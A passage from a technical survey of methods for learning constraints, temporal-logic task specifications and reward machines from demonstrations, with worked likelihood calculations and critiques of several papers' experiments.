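| Point robot around an obstacle | 0 / 9.8 | 0 / 80.6 | 0 / 86.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 5.0 / 95.0 | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 |
| Car around an obstacle | 69.3 / 6.4 | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Quadrotor above the ground | 75.0 / 0 | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 |

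The inferred constraint did much better than the boundary method on three of the four tasks. Yang and Sibai describe its performance as comparable to that of the true labels. That is fair for the pendulum and perhaps the car, but not for the quadrotor. Training the quadrotor's barrier in every round took about 25% longer and reduced the collision rate to 9.3%, which is still six times the rate with true labels.

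The demonstrations were also unusually easy to learn from. They came from automatic controllers with their own safety filters, so the expert departed from the reference controller mainly for safety. Yang and Sibai point out that if an expert departs from it for any other reason, the learner may mark safe states as unsafe.

Performance also depended strongly on the threshold at which the constraint network classifies a state as unsafe, which ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 across the four tasks. The paper recommends trying several values on validation data. Comparing the collision rates for these values requires someone who can recognise a failure, even if nobody can write down the failure set in advance.

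## Inferring pass-or-fail task specifications with maximum entropy

Constraints that apply to each state or step separately cannot express the nurse's rule of checking a name before giving a drug, unless the state records whether the name has been checked. Scobee and Sastry place constraints within a broader class, Boolean specifications, which a trajectory passes or fails as a whole. Marcell Vazquez-Chanlatte, Sanjit Seshia and their co-authors, mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, have published a series of methods for inferring such specifications from demonstrations.

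*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017; presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018) defines a specification φ as the set of all trajectories of a fixed length that count as doing the task. In its example, a robot on a grid of coloured tiles must reach a yellow charging tile without touching red lava. If it steps into blue water, it must also cross a brown drying tile before it recharges, so it has to remember whether it is wet.

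### Combining tasks with "and"

The main argument for pass-or-fail specifications is that a learner can infer them separately and combine them later. Each specification is the set of trajectories that pass, so a trajectory satisfies "A and B" if it belongs to both sets. The combined reward is the smaller of the two individual rewards, each 0 or 1, so the agent earns 1 only by doing both tasks.

Adding two learned rewards gives no such guarantee. Suppose a robot in a corridor must visit rooms at positions x = 0 and x = 10. A learner infers a reward of −x² per step from demonstrations of the first task and −(x − 10)² from demonstrations of the second. Each reward alone sends the robot to the right room. Their sum is highest at x = 5, so a robot that maximises the sum will wait halfway and visit neither. The specification "eventually 0 and eventually 10" requires both visits.

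Even a single learned reward can fail after a small change to the environment. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used ordinary maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward for recharging without touching lava. With a discount factor of 0.69, a robot maximising this reward did the task correctly. When they removed one charging tile, the robot maximising the same reward crossed lava to reach another. A different discount factor could correct the behaviour in this grid, but someone would have to notice the problem and find a value that works.

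Pass-or-fail marks also lose information. If the robot cannot do both tasks, every trajectory scores 0, so the specification does not rank one failure above another. It also does not rank a quick success above a slow one. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues reply that a task can often supply the missing preference. For example, a runner who risks losing at every moment will run fast just to satisfy "win the race".

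### Doing better than chance

To infer a specification, the learner compares how often the demonstrator satisfies it with how often random behaviour would. Let p be the demonstrator's success rate and c the chance rate, which is the probability that uniformly random actions satisfy φ. The maximum-entropy model then gives a demonstration τ the probability

P(τ | φ) = P_random(τ) · p/c if τ satisfies φ, and

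P(τ | φ) = P_random(τ) · (1 − p)/(1 − c) if it does not.

This follows from giving every success the same reward and every failure none. The model can raise the total probability of success from c to p, but the reward does not distinguish between successes, so they keep the relative probabilities they have under random behaviour.

If k of N demonstrations satisfy φ, the log-likelihood is therefore

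constant + k ln(p/c) + (N − k) ln((1 − p)/(1 − c)),

where the constant is the same for every candidate. The learner estimates p as k/N.

Suppose nine of ten demonstrations satisfy each of two candidate specifications, which random behaviour satisfies with probability 0.5 and 0.1 respectively. For the first candidate, each success multiplies the likelihood by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and the failure multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, for a total of about 40. For the second, the factors are 9 and 1/9, for a total of about 43 million. The rarer candidate's likelihood is therefore higher by a factor of 5⁹ × 5/9, or about 1.09 million.

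The formula also gives a high score to a specification that the demonstrator satisfies much less often than chance. If random behaviour touches lava in nine of ten runs and the demonstrator does so in only one, "touch the lava" gets the same score as "avoid the lava". Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues rule out the first by assuming that the demonstrator does at least as well as chance.

When the demonstrator never fails, N demonstrations multiply the likelihood by 1/c^N. Scobee and Sastry's greedy algorithm is based on the same formula, but with a nominal reward in place of random behaviour. Both methods have the weakness that the likelihood alone is highest for a specification that forbids everything the demonstrator didn't do. Here, the learner avoids this answer only because someone has limited the candidate specifications.

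Chance rates also depend on how long the recording is. If a random agent has a 10% chance of finding the charger in any ten steps, it has a 65% chance in a hundred, so reaching the charger in the longer recording is much weaker evidence of intent.

### Searching 930 candidates

In the experiment, the robot started with the rules that it should recharge and avoid lava, and had to infer the drying rule from five demonstrations. A small grammar over the four colours produced 930 possible rules, including odd ones such as a rule that the robot should be wet before entering lava.

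Computing a chance rate exactly took about 0.4 seconds on average, so the learner is designed to compute few of them. It first orders the candidate rules by strictness. If everything that satisfies rule A also satisfies rule B, and the same demonstrations satisfy both, A scores at least as well as B, so the learner can skip B. The learner computed only 172 chance rates, finished in about 95 seconds and returned exactly the drying rule. The robot could then use "and" to combine this rule with the one it already had.

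### Wind, luck and causal entropy

Like the greedy algorithm's model, the original formula makes wrong predictions when actions have random results. Suppose a robot can take a safe route that always succeeds or a risky one that succeeds half the time. Random behaviour chooses each route equally often, so two thirds of its successes come from the safe route and one third from the risky one. The formula keeps these proportions, so it predicts that a demonstrator who never fails will take the risky route one time in three and always succeed on it, even though that route fails half the time.

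*Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) replaces the formula with the causal-entropy model. Under this model, the predicted agent can avoid failure only by always taking the safe route.

This change also lets a learner infer a task from a failed attempt. Suppose the robot heads for the charger but fails because wind pushes it off course. With an assumed success rate of 0.9, the original formula multiplies the likelihood by 0.1/(1 − c). This is 0.2 for c = 0.5 and 0.11 for c = 0.1, so the failure counts most against the tasks that are hardest to do by accident. In a test with one failed demonstration, the original model ranked the true task below two simpler candidates and below random behaviour. The causal model rated the true task more than three times as likely as any of these, because the robot's choices made sense for that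 task even though it failed.

### Compressing a billion futures

Causal entropy requires the backward calculation that McPherson and colleagues used for constraints. Here, the value of a situation depends on everything that has happened so far, so the obvious approach is to calculate over a tree of all possible histories. With four moves and two outcomes per move (slipping or not), ten steps produce 8¹⁰ branches, or about 1.1 billion.

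Most of this tree is repetition. Once the robot has touched lava, for example, every later branch ends in failure. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia represent the tree as a binary decision diagram, a compact graph for a yes-or-no function of many bits. Two bits encode each move, and five coin flips encode a 1-in-32 chance of slipping. The function returns yes if the sequence of moves and flips satisfies the task. To shrink the graph, the algorithm merges identical parts and skips any bit that cannot change the answer. It builds the small graph without first building the tree.

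The algorithm then runs the backward calculation on this graph. Choices that cannot affect success still add to the agent's entropy, so the algorithm adds ln 4 to the value for each four-way choice it skips. It also uses binary search to adjust the agent's rationality until the predicted success rate matches the demonstrated one.

If a finite automaton can check the task, the graph grows at most linearly with the episode's length, and the whole computation is polynomial in that length and in the numbers of states, actions and automaton states. This avoids the full tree's exponential growth, but Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia note that someone who already has the automaton can also avoid it by adding the automaton's state and the time step to the robot's position. On their 8 × 8 grid, that would take at least 2,560 entries, while none of their diagrams had more than 1,913 nodes. The automaton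 itself can be exponentially large in the worst case.

They tested the method on six demonstrations of the full task, which the robot had to finish within ten steps. In one demonstration, the robot kept slipping and ran out of time to dry off. The scores are log-likelihoods relative to random behaviour.

| Candidate task | Nodes in the diagram | Time to build it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 1 | 0.48 s | 0 |
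| Avoid lava | 1,797 | 1.5 s | −22 |
| Recharge | 1,628 | 1.2 s | 5 |
| Don't recharge while wet | 850 | 1.6 s | −10 |
| Avoid lava and recharge | 523 | 1.9 s | 4 |
| Avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | 1,913 | 1.5 s | −2 |
| Recharge and don't recharge while wet | 1,842 | 2 s | 15 |
| All three | 577 | 1.6 s | 27 |

The true task was the most likely candidate despite the failed demonstration, by a factor of about 160,000 over the runner-up. The argument about composition has a limit, though, because the evidence for rules joined with "and" can't be found by combining the evidence for each rule. In the table, two of the three rules scored worse than random behaviour when tested alone, so a learner that judged each rule separately would have rejected both.

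This experiment compared only eight candidates, which Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia chose by hand. They left open how a learner should find candidates.

### Searching all finite automata

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021) address that question in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*. Their method, DISS, can search among all finite automata over a given set of events. There are infinitely many, and even with four states and four events there are about 69 billion ways to choose the transitions and accepting states (counting duplicates). The learner also doesn't know beforehand how much memory the task needs.

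A learner can improve a numerical reward by following a gradient, but it cannot improve an automaton this way because an automaton changes in discrete steps. Redirecting one transition can change the pass-or-fail result for infinitely many sequences.

DISS gets around this by guessing labels for individual paths. It repeats three steps:

1. Find small automata that accept every path labelled a success and reject every path labelled a failure, and pick one of them. At the start there are no labels.
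2. Compute how a noisy expert would act if this automaton were the task, using the causal-entropy planner.
3. Find a point where the demonstrator's behaviour is surprising, generate a path that departs from the demonstration there, and give it the opposite label from the one the automaton gives it.

The first step is a standard problem with good solvers. In the third step, DISS does have a gradient to follow, because the expert's probability of each choice depends smoothly on the values of the alternatives. If the expert passed up an attractive alternative, lowering its value would make the demonstration less surprising. To lower it, DISS picks a path that takes the alternative and succeeds under the current automaton, and labels it a failure. (As printed, the sampling formula favours points with the smallest gradients, but the worked example makes clear that the largest are intended.)

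In the motivating example, wind pushes the robot into water. The robot then detours across a drying tile instead of going straight to the charger. This detour would be surprising if the task were only to recharge and avoid lava. DISS therefore tentatively labels the direct path from the water to the charger as a failure, and the next automaton must reject that path.

For example, suppose the demonstrator reaches a fork where both continuations succeed under the current automaton. The model gives each a probability of one half, so the demonstrator's choice has a surprise of −ln 0.5, or 0.69. Now suppose the next automaton rejects the other continuation. With the values from the DISS experiments, 10 for success and 0 for failure, the probability of the demonstrator's choice rises to 99.995% and the surprise falls almost to zero.

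DISS scores each automaton by its energy, which is the number of bits needed to describe it plus the total surprise of the demonstrations. An extra rule therefore lowers the energy only if it reduces the surprise by more than it lengthens the description. Because some guessed labels are wrong, DISS uses simulated annealing, which occasionally accepts a worse automaton and periodically returns to one of the best found so far.

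### One or two demonstrations

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues ran two tests of DISS on the coloured grid. In the first, DISS received one unfinished demonstration, along with the requirements that the robot recharge and avoid lava. In the second, it received two complete demonstrations and could return any automaton over the four colours. It received no labels indicating whether the demonstrations had succeeded.

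They compared DISS with listing automata from the smallest upward, and with a version of DISS that ignores the size of the gradient and picks departure points at random. DISS found automata with lower energy in far fewer iterations. In the first test, it needed fewer than six. The total running times were closer:

| Test | DISS | Random departure points | Listing by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unfinished demonstration | 353 s | 464 s | 820 s |
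| Two complete demonstrations | 542 s | 764 s | 617 s |

Computing the expert's behaviour for each new automaton took most of this time.

In both tests, the best automaton included the drying rule. With two demonstrations, DISS also learned that touching lava means permanent failure. But neither automaton matched the true task exactly. They differed from it mainly on sequences that the robot could hardly produce on this grid within the 15-step horizon, so the demonstrations contained almost no evidence about those sequences.

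### How the list of candidates shapes the answer

When two automata fit the demonstrations equally well, the preference for short descriptions determines which one is chosen. Lauffer, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations*, changed only this part of the method, describing a task as several small automata that must all accept. On the same grid and demonstrations, this version recovered the true task exactly, in a similar time.

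The grid and the demonstrator's behaviour were the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the new way of describing tasks. It suited this task, which is itself three rules joined by "and", but it might favour the wrong answer for a task such as "recharge or return to base". Other researchers restrict candidates more tightly by allowing only formulas that fit a few templates.

DISS also simplifies the paths before it looks for automata, by deleting white tiles and merging consecutive tiles of the same colour. This makes the search easier, but it means DISS cannot learn a rule such as "stay on the drying tile for three steps".

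A description of the task in words can supply some of the missing information. In *L*LM*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024) give a language model such a description and let DISS query it about whether particular sequences are acceptable. The model can answer yes, no or unsure, and its definite answers become labelled examples. With up to 32 queries per iteration, the search often reached the energy of the true task. The original DISS, which makes no queries, never reached it within the allowed iterations. So although the earlier experiment showed that DISS searches better than two simple alternatives, it did not show that DISS finds the best automaton.

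Letting the model answer "unsure" helped because it otherwise invented answers that the description did not support. Even when the description contained all three rules, the search needed 5 to 15 iterations with demonstrations. The model was Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, and the search might need fewer iterations with a stronger model.

### Given labels, given dynamics and one grid

All these methods receive the event labels in advance. If nobody has defined "drying tile" as an event, no candidate can contain the drying rule, and the learner will explain the detour in some other way or not at all. The likelihood can account for an occasional labelling error by treating the demonstration as a failure, but it cannot correct for a sensor that always makes the same mistake.

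The methods also need the dynamics, because chance rates depend on them. In the example with nine successes out of ten, the million-to-one preference depends on a chance rate of 0.1 for the rarer candidate, and it disappears if the true rate is 0.5. DISS also uses the dynamics in its planner, which must predict what an expert would do under each candidate.

The evidence from demonstrations is narrow too. All five papers use small grids of coloured tiles, and the main task in each combines the same rules about lava, water and charging. These experiments show that the mechanism works, but they don't show how well it would work with a real robot's sensors or with many more kinds of event.

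*Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2026) criticises the original method as slow because it has so many formulas to consider. This criticism applies less to DISS, which searches automata directly. Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues instead adapt algorithms that infer a grammar from example strings by merging states, and they prevent any merge that would break safety rules supplied by the user. The resulting automaton also assigns a probability to each transition. A planner treats these probabilities as the demonstrator's preferences among acceptable ways of doing the task and weighs them against the robot's costs. A plain pass-or-fail specification does not include such preferences. The method still takes event labels as given.

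Cuellar, Siu and Shah (2025), in *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration*, also correct for chance, but in a task without any sequence of actions. They infer rules for packing a box, such as "every red object touches a wall". Their learner lists the rules that all the demonstrations satisfy, then keeps a rule only if random placements would have less than a 5% chance of satisfying it every time. If 100 unintended rules were just under this threshold, about five could still pass by accident.

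In a test of the learner, 35 people studied eight arrangements built from 12 rules and then made eight of their own. The learner recovered each rule from the arrangements of between 74% and 100% of participants, depending on the rule. When participants wrote the rules in the formal language, which they had only just learned, each rule appeared in 0% to 86% of their answers. Their descriptions in ordinary English did better, with each rule appearing in 3% to 94%, but still often left rules out.

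The study also tested whether random behaviour can reasonably stand in for the behaviour of a person with no particular rule in mind. For 15 participants, the learner estimated chance rates from arrangements that other people had made before seeing any pattern. For 20 others, it estimated them from random placement. The two groups rated the results about the same, but they were too small to rule out a modest difference. Placing a few blocks at random may also resemble human behaviour more closely than moving a robot at random does.

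## Learning temporal-logic formulas from table-setting demonstrations

Someone setting a table puts the large plate down before the small plate that sits on it. A snapshot of the finished table does not show whether the person followed this order, so a reward that depends only on where the dishes are cannot enforce it. In *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (NeurIPS 2018), Shah, Kamath and colleagues infer such rules as formulas in linear temporal logic and test their method on table setting. Unlike DISS, which searches all finite automata, the method considers only formulas built from three templates and returns a probability for each. Shah, Kamath and colleagues extended it in *Supervised Bayesian specification inference from demonstrations* (2023) to learn from bad examples as well as good ones.

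### Three templates and a prior

Each formula is a list of clauses joined by "and". A clause can take one of three forms:

- G τ: condition τ always holds. For example, the person's hands never touch the centrepiece.
- π → F ω: if π holds at the start, event ω eventually happens. If the menu includes dessert, the dessert spoon eventually goes on the table.
- π → (¬ω₂ U ω₁): if π holds at the start, ω₂ does not happen until ω₁ has. The bowl does not go down until the small plate has.

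As with the rules for the coloured grid, someone can add or remove one clause of the formula without changing the rest. The learner receives the list of possible events and the labelling function, so it only has to select the clauses. It cannot learn a rule such as "put out either the mug or the glass", because no template contains "or".

Before seeing any data, the learner gives each possible "always" or "eventually" clause an 80% chance of belonging to the formula. Orderings need more care, because a random set of them could contradict itself. Shah and colleagues tried three priors:

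- Single chain: every event has a fixed place in one sequence, and all sequences are equally likely.
- Several chains: the learner shuffles the events and cuts the sequence after each one with probability 0.3. Order matters within a piece but not between pieces.
- Forest: the events form trees. Each event must come before everything below it in its tree, but separate branches can proceed in any order.

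For three objects A, B and C, the several-chains prior assigns 49% of its probability to the six complete orders, 42% to rules that order only one pair, and 9% to having no order. It cannot represent "A before both B and C, which can come in either order", but the forest prior can. None of the three priors can represent "A and B, in either order, before C".

### Why stricter formulas score higher

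Suppose four demonstrations all place A, then B, then C. Of the six possible orders, the full ordering permits only this one, while "A before B" alone permits three: ABC, ACB and CAB. If demonstrators are equally likely to choose any permitted order, each demonstration has probability 1 under the full ordering and 1/3 under the looser rule. The four demonstrations together are therefore 3⁴ = 81 times as likely under the full ordering.

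Shah and colleagues use a cruder calculation, because the number of ways to satisfy a formula usually depends on the environment and the demonstrator. They assume that random behaviour satisfies each clause independently with probability 1/2, and so satisfies all N clauses of a formula with probability 1/2ᴺ. Each demonstration that satisfies the formula therefore multiplies the formula's likelihood by 2ᴺ. They note that this matches Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' equation when the demonstrator almost never fails and the chance rate is 1/2ᴺ.

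The full ordering has three clauses (A before B, B before C and A before C), and the looser rule has one, so the ratio is 4 per demonstration and 256 over four. This exceeds 81 because three coin tosses have eight outcomes, two of which are impossible as orderings, such as A before B, B before C and C before A. The exaggeration grows with the number of objects. A full ordering of eight dishes has 28 clauses, so each demonstration favours it over no ordering by about 268 million to 1, although there are only 40,320 possible orders.

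### When a habit looks like a rule

Both calculations assume that the demonstrator chooses an order afresh each time. But many people pick a convenient order once and keep to it. If the true rule is "A before B", such a person has a one-in-three chance of settling on ABC and then repeating it in every demonstration, so the demonstrations after the first add no evidence about the rule.

The table shows how much this matters under the several-chains prior.

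| Assumption about the four demonstrations | Full ordering against "A before B" | Probability of the full ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss for each clause | 256 to 1 | 99% |
| Fresh, even choice each time | 81 to 1 | 97% |
| One choice, then habit | 3 to 1 | 49% |

The probability in the last row is 49%, the same as the prior gave to complete orders before any demonstration. The learner has found out which complete order to consider, but nothing about whether that order is a rule. Demonstrations from four people who each chose their own order would be much better evidence than four from one person.

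### Waypoints and dinner plates

There are too many formulas to score individually, so Shah and colleagues draw 10,000 samples with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which Papadimitriou and colleagues used for constraints. In Shah and colleagues' worked example, two demonstrations complete two subtasks in opposite orders. Suppose the sampler's current formula is "do both" and the next candidate adds an order. The candidate fits one demonstration better, but the other violates it, so the sampler will probably reject it.

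They first tested the method on a simulated agent that had to visit waypoints and avoid five threats. They measured similarity by dividing the number of clauses that the inferred and true formulas share by the number that appear in either. The results depended on the true ordering:

- With four waypoints in a fixed order, the forest prior did better when there were few demonstrations. The several-chains prior recovered the exact formula from a larger set, while the forest prior still missed some orderings after 30 demonstrations.
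- With five waypoints, three of them in a fixed order, both priors placed the true formula among their five most probable after 10 demonstrations.
- With five waypoints in any order, both priors ranked the true formula first after 10 demonstrations.

On the fixed-order task, Shah and colleagues also tried a likelihood that gives the same score to every formula the data satisfy. It favoured simple formulas that specified little of the task, so some preference for strict formulas is needed when every example is a success.

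Six people gave 71 demonstrations of setting a dinner table with eight dishes, while a motion-capture system tracked the dishes and the people's wrists. The true rules were to avoid the centrepiece, place every dish that the meal required, and put down the large plate, the small plate and the bowl in that order. With the several-chains prior, the true formula was among the five most probable for every size of training set.

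The forest prior added false orderings. Even with all 71 demonstrations, its most probable formula required placing the fork before the spoon, although four demonstrations broke this rule. Shah and colleagues intended one violation to cancel four demonstrations that obey a formula, so the four violations cancel 16 of the 67 that obeyed, leaving 51 in favour. Given enough demonstrations, any habit that people follow more than four times in five would pass the same test. The likelihood also treats the 71 demonstrations as independent, although they came from only six people.

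Shah and colleagues report a similarity of over 90% to the true formula in both the waypoint and dinner-table tests. A formula can score that high and still contain a false ordering. The true dinner-table formula has 12 clauses (one for the centrepiece, eight for the dishes and three for the order), so a formula with all 12 and one false addition scores 12/13, or 92%. The researchers say extra orderings do not cause incorrect behaviour. A robot that wrongly learns to place forks before spoons will still set the table properly, but if the forks are in the dishwasher, it will wait for them before putting out any spoons.

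### What labelled failures add

An anonymous reviewer for NIPS (2018) objected that the tests did not match the paper's motivation. Shah and colleagues had argued that people can often judge whether a task was done properly before they can do it themselves, but anyone can set a table. The extension includes a task that fits the motivation better, in which an expert judges simulated air-combat exercises.

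It also allows the expert to label examples as bad. A single label can resolve an ambiguity that would remain if the expert only repeated the same demonstration. For example, a learner that has seen only A, B, C might then receive a label for the order A, C, B. If that order is acceptable, the full ordering is wrong. If it is unacceptable, the learner can discard "A before B" and keep only the full ordering and "B before C". A second label, for B, A, C, would distinguish those two.

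However, bad examples do little to remove unnecessary clauses. Under the extended likelihood, a bad example multiplies the likelihood of every formula it violates by 2ᴺ/(2ᴺ − 1), which is close to 1 for all but the shortest formulas. A good example still multiplies the likelihood of a formula it satisfies by 2 for each extra clause.

The data came from 24 simulated exercises. For each one, the expert decided whether the friendly side had gained air superiority, destroyed its target and kept its losses to 25%. In an earlier version of the paper, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019) compared their predictions on held-out exercises with those of recurrent neural networks. Their own predictions had weighted F1 scores, which combine precision and recall over both outcomes, of 0.67, 0.71 and 0.88 for the three objectives. The networks scored 0.53, 0.53 and 0.48, because they always predicted the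 more common outcome.

The 2023 version adds a transformer, a newer kind of network, which beat the formulas on two of the three objectives. But when the training data contained only successes, the transformer classified every exercise as a success, while Shah and colleagues could still learn useful formulas. So their method's clearest advantage is that it can work without labelled failures.

The formulas also let people check what the learner had inferred. The formula for limiting losses correctly capped them at 25%, but it also required the friendly side to release its weapons and shoot down 75% of the enemy. These events often accompanied success but had nothing to do with the objective. The learner had again inferred a requirement from a common pattern, although this time its data included labelled failures.

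### Searching formulas by violation cost

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, search for formulas without restricting them to a few templates. They score a formula by its violation cost, the smallest number of time steps one would have to delete from a trajectory to make it satisfy the formula, with later steps counting less. A robot that breaks "always stay dry" once therefore has a much lower violation cost than one that is always wet, although both fail the formula.

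The learner uses genetic programming to search for formulas that have few symbols and give the demonstrator a low violation cost compared with random behaviour. It mutates a population of 100 formulas and swaps parts between them for 50 generations, then returns the formulas that no other formula in the run beats on both fit and length.

In the simplest test, an agent tried to be in a "good" state, but each attempt had only a 1% chance of success. It kept trying throughout three ten-step demonstrations and succeeded once. A learner that used only the states found the correct formula, "always good", in 2 of 20 runs. In the other 18, it returned a formula that nothing can satisfy, which fitted the states equally well. A second version, which calculates what the demonstrator's actions would lead to on average, found the correct formula in all 20 runs. The causal-entropy methods for specifications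 later used the same idea to learn from failed attempts.

The second test used a vacuum-cleaning robot that had to keep vacuuming until the room was clean. The search never returned this rule among its best answers, because "the room is always eventually clean" was shorter and fitted slightly better. Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that such simpler formulas may describe the behaviour better, since they lead to the same trajectories. The two formulas would differ in a room that someone else might clean, where the shorter one would let the robot do nothing. The search took about nine hours for a problem with only 77 states, so allowing it to consider any formula makes it slow.

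### Using the cost of a detour as evidence

The methods so far need someone to define the events in advance. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, can learn where the relevant regions are as well as how the formula combines them. They assume that the demonstrator is trying to minimise a cost, such as distance, while satisfying the formula. Their algorithm repeats two steps:

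1. Propose a formula. A mixed-integer program looks for a formula and region boundaries that every demonstration satisfies and that meet the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. It starts with the smallest formulas and allows larger ones only when none of the smaller ones work.
2. Look for a counterexample. A planner searches for a trajectory that satisfies the proposed formula at a much lower cost than the demonstration. As in the group's 2018 work on constraints, any such trajectory must break the true rule, so the next proposal has to reject it.

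The counterexamples play the part of labelled failures, so nobody has to spill a drink to show the robot what not to do.

In the main test, a seven-jointed robot arm had to press a tap's button, grasp a cup and deliver it to a customer, keeping the cup upright once grasped. The two human demonstrations, recorded in virtual reality, were not optimal, so Chou and colleagues allowed each to have a cost up to 70% above the optimum. A counterexample therefore counted only if its cost was less than 59% of the demonstration's.

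The first two proposals let the robot visit the button and the cup in either order. The planner found lower-cost trajectories that took the cup first, and the third proposal was the true formula. Each round took about 30 minutes. The program already had good estimates of the regions' locations, so this test mainly shows that it can recover the formula's structure. In another test, it learned the regions, the formula and the weights in the cost function from four demonstrations by a simulated drone. With only one demonstration, it had mistaken the building the drone had to avoid for a place to visit.

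Chou and colleagues also show when demonstrations fail to reveal a required order. A robot had to visit a mug, then a coffee machine, then a goal. On one floor plan, this was also the most efficient order, and the learner did not infer that the coffee machine had to come before the goal. On another, the learner inferred this rule because the robot doubled back to reach the coffee machine first, when going to the goal first would have been more efficient.

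This approach handles habits differently. If A, B and C lie along the demonstrator's path, placing them in that order saves effort, so Chou and colleagues' learner need not infer a rule to explain the order, however often the demonstrator repeats it, whereas each repetition raises the probability that Shah and colleagues' learner assigns to a rule. A habit that takes enough extra effort would still mislead both learners. Chou and colleagues also need to know what the demonstrator was trying to minimise, at least up to some unknown weights. They can guarantee finding the shortest consistent formula only if their planner never misses a counterexample, which was not assured for the planner they used for complicated robots.

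### Asking questions and using language models

When two formulas fit the same demonstrations, a learner can also distinguish them by querying a sequence that satisfies only one of them, such as the order A, C, B above. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) takes this approach, and *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) addresses uncertainty in the demonstrations.

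Language models can also propose candidate formulas. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (2025) translates a description in words and uses a grammar to constrain the translation. In *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (2025), a language model generates formulas and an automaton-based test called language inclusion checks them. The test checks whether every sequence that one automaton accepts is also accepted by another. It can therefore catch a formula that permits something a safety rule forbids, but it can't detect when a safe formula describes the wrong task.

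Demonstrations could help catch the second kind of error. A language model could propose formulas from a person's instructions, and a likelihood like that of Shah and colleagues could then rank them by how well they fit the person's behaviour. The instructions would also help distinguish requirements from habits, since someone explaining how to set a table will probably mention that the small plate goes on the large one, but is less likely to insist on placing the fork before the spoon. L\*LM already works in a similar way, combining a language model's answers with demonstrations to learn automata.

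## Recovering reward machines from an expert's behaviour

A pass-or-fail specification suits a task that ends, such as setting a table. A guard who patrols between two gates never finishes and must keep alternating between them. A reward machine can represent this task by emitting a reward at each correct visit and then moving to a stage in which the other gate comes next.

In most work on learning reward machines, the learner sees the rewards. If an agent earns 1 on reaching gate A, and then 0 when it steps out and comes straight back, the rewards alone show that the two visits happened at different stages of the task. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples*, make the agent look for such evidence. The agent tries to bring about particular sequences of events to find out what rewards they produce.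 Once a machine fits all the results, the agent uses it to train a policy until some reward contradicts the machine, and then corrects the machine. In two simulated worlds, this method reached an optimal policy at least 88.8% faster than the methods they compared it with. One of these was JIRP, which infers the machine and the policy together from whatever the agent happens to experience.

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, infer a reward machine from an expert's choices. The learner is given a model of the environment, the event that belongs to each state, and the exact probability that the expert takes each action in each state after each history of events up to some length. It is not given the rewards or the machine's current state, which Shehab and colleagues call a node to distinguish it from a state of the environment.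 They assume that the expert follows the maximum-entropy model.

### The same cell after different histories

A corridor has three cells, A, M and B, and the event in each cell is the cell's name. The expert can step left or right, and stays put if it walks into a wall. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching A, then another for reaching B, then another for returning to A, and so on.

Whichever way the expert steps from M, it arrives at one end with the other end due next. Only the immediate reward of 1 separates the two moves. With the weight on randomness that Shehab and colleagues use, the expert therefore steps toward the correct end with probability e/(1 + e), or 73%. If it always starts in A, the learner sees this when the expert is in M:

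| Events so far | Probability of stepping right |
|---|---|
| A, M | 73% |
| A, M, B, M | 27% |
| A, M, B, M, A, M | 73% |

The expert chooses its action based only on its cell and the machine's node. Its cell is M in every row, so the 73% and the 27% must come from different nodes. The histories (A, M) and (A, M, B, M) therefore cannot lead to the same node. Shehab and colleagues call such a pair of histories a negative example.

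Two different nodes can produce the same action probabilities, so matching behaviour does not show that two histories lead to the same node.

The prefix-tree policy lists these probabilities for each cell and each history that can lead to it. The name comes from the way histories branch as they get longer. The policy's depth is the length of the longest history in the list.

### Searching for the smallest machine

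The learner describes a possible machine with yes-or-no variables. The variable b(i, k, j) is 1 if event k moves the machine from node i to node j, so a machine with n nodes and K events needs n²K variables. They must satisfy these conditions:

- Each event leads from each node to exactly one node.
- The two histories in every negative example end in different nodes.
- Optionally, repeating an event immediately changes nothing. This suits tasks in which it does not matter how long a stage lasts.

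A SAT solver then looks for a machine. This kind of program either finds values that satisfy a set of logical conditions or proves that none exist. The learner starts with one node and adds another each time the solver finds no machine. This favours small machines, which is necessary because a machine with a separate node for every history would fit any behaviour.

In the corridor, one node is not enough, because every history would end at the same node. With two nodes, the no-repeat condition leaves 27 possible machines. The negative example from the top two rows of the table cuts these to three, and the one from the bottom two rows cuts them to two. In both remaining machines, M never changes the node. In one, A leads to node 2 and B to node 1, and in the other these are swapped.

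The learner then has to find the rewards. It pairs each cell with a node, which gives an ordinary MDP, and applies standard inverse reinforcement learning, allowing rewards to depend only on the node and the next event.

### Machines that behaviour cannot separate

Both surviving machines start in node 1, so they differ only in which end is due at the start. An expert who always begins in A behaves the same under either one, because the first event leads to the stage where B is due, and the machines behave identically from then on. If the expert sometimes started in M, it would tend to go left, which only the true machine explains.

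Shehab and colleagues call two reward machines policy-equivalent if their optimal experts have the same action probabilities after every history the environment allows. A learner can't distinguish equivalent machines by watching the expert longer, so it can at best recover some member of the equivalent group. The usual ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning is a special case, since a machine with one node is a Markovian reward.

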